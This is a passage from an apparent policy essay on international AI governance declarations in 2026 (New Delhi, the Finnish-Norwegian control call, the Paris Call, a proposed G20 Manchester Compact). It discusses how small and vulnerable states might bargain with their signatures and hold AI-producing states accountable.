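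### What a signature is worth

The declarations of 2026 offer quicker results but are not binding. In February, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement in New Delhi that called for secure and trustworthy AI but contained no concrete commitments to regulate it, according to The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). The statement resembles the early climate texts that large emitters could accept because so little was required of them.

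The most ambitious text is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint appeal by Norway and Finland. It asks for mandatory tests before release, and for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model's abilities cross a threshold. Outsiders could use a right to a meeting at that point. But of the twenty states on the original list, Singapore was the only member of AOSIS and none was a least developed country. The list had grown to 32 states by late November, according to Global Issues. The vulnerable states would have more say over such an institution if they joined before its rules were written.

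The signatories of the Paris Call, which France launched on 9 November, include companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits signatories to publishing the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format and creating a public store of testing tools. A ministry that can't test a model itself could make good use of these. But the companies promise to meet standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, and a company with no business in Vanuatu has little reason to care what Vanuatu's authorities think.

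President Emmanuel Macron of France wants to make acceptance of the Paris principles a condition for access to markets. That would give the European Union leverage but Barbados almost none. African states might have some leverage if they acted together, since they have about 1.5 billion people, though many are still too poor to be valuable customers.

Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that the compact would cover human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. The United States and China are both G20 members, so the compact could include the two governments that matter most. No small island or least developed country has its own seat. The African Union has one, which its members could use to ask that any warning about a dangerous incident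 go to every country, not only to G20 members.

Guterres's framework would include everyone, but Gill said it is neither a treaty nor regulation. Guterres has also proposed a fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity. AI producers could then offer training and computing power voluntarily and without admitting liability, much as donors pay into the loss and damage fund.

Small states mainly have their signature to trade. Sponsors want signatures from every region because a text that only rich countries sign looks like a club's rules. In return, a small state could ask for a seat on whatever body interprets the text, or for test results in a form its officials can use. It could also attach a short declaration that reserves its legal rights, as Fiji and Nauru did with the climate convention.

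### Accusing a supplier

A government that accused AI producers of domination would be accusing its own suppliers. Bolivia and Ecuador lost American climate aid after the Copenhagen summit. With AI, a producer state could cut off software that a tax office uses every day. This is probably the most serious risk of making the accusation, and it grows as a country relies more on foreign models. Vulnerable states therefore have a reason to make the accusation before they depend on AI, and to keep a backup that nobody abroad controls.

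In another way, the accusation would be easier to make than it was for climate. Some of the accused already agree with part of it, since Amodei is asking for a law that would limit his own company. A small state can quote him without accusing anyone of colonialism. It would also have allies among American voters, who face the same danger and can do more about it.

Vulnerable states can make the charge without choosing between the complaint about access and the complaint about risk. The American officials who can cut off Barbados's access to a model can also decide whether to let a company train a more dangerous one, and Barbados has no say in either decision. Vulnerable states could demand notice, a hearing and reasons for both decisions, and G77 members friendly to China could support that more easily than a demand to slow AI development. The governments would still disagree about what to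 say at the hearing, because some would ask for access to the model and others would ask the company not to build it.
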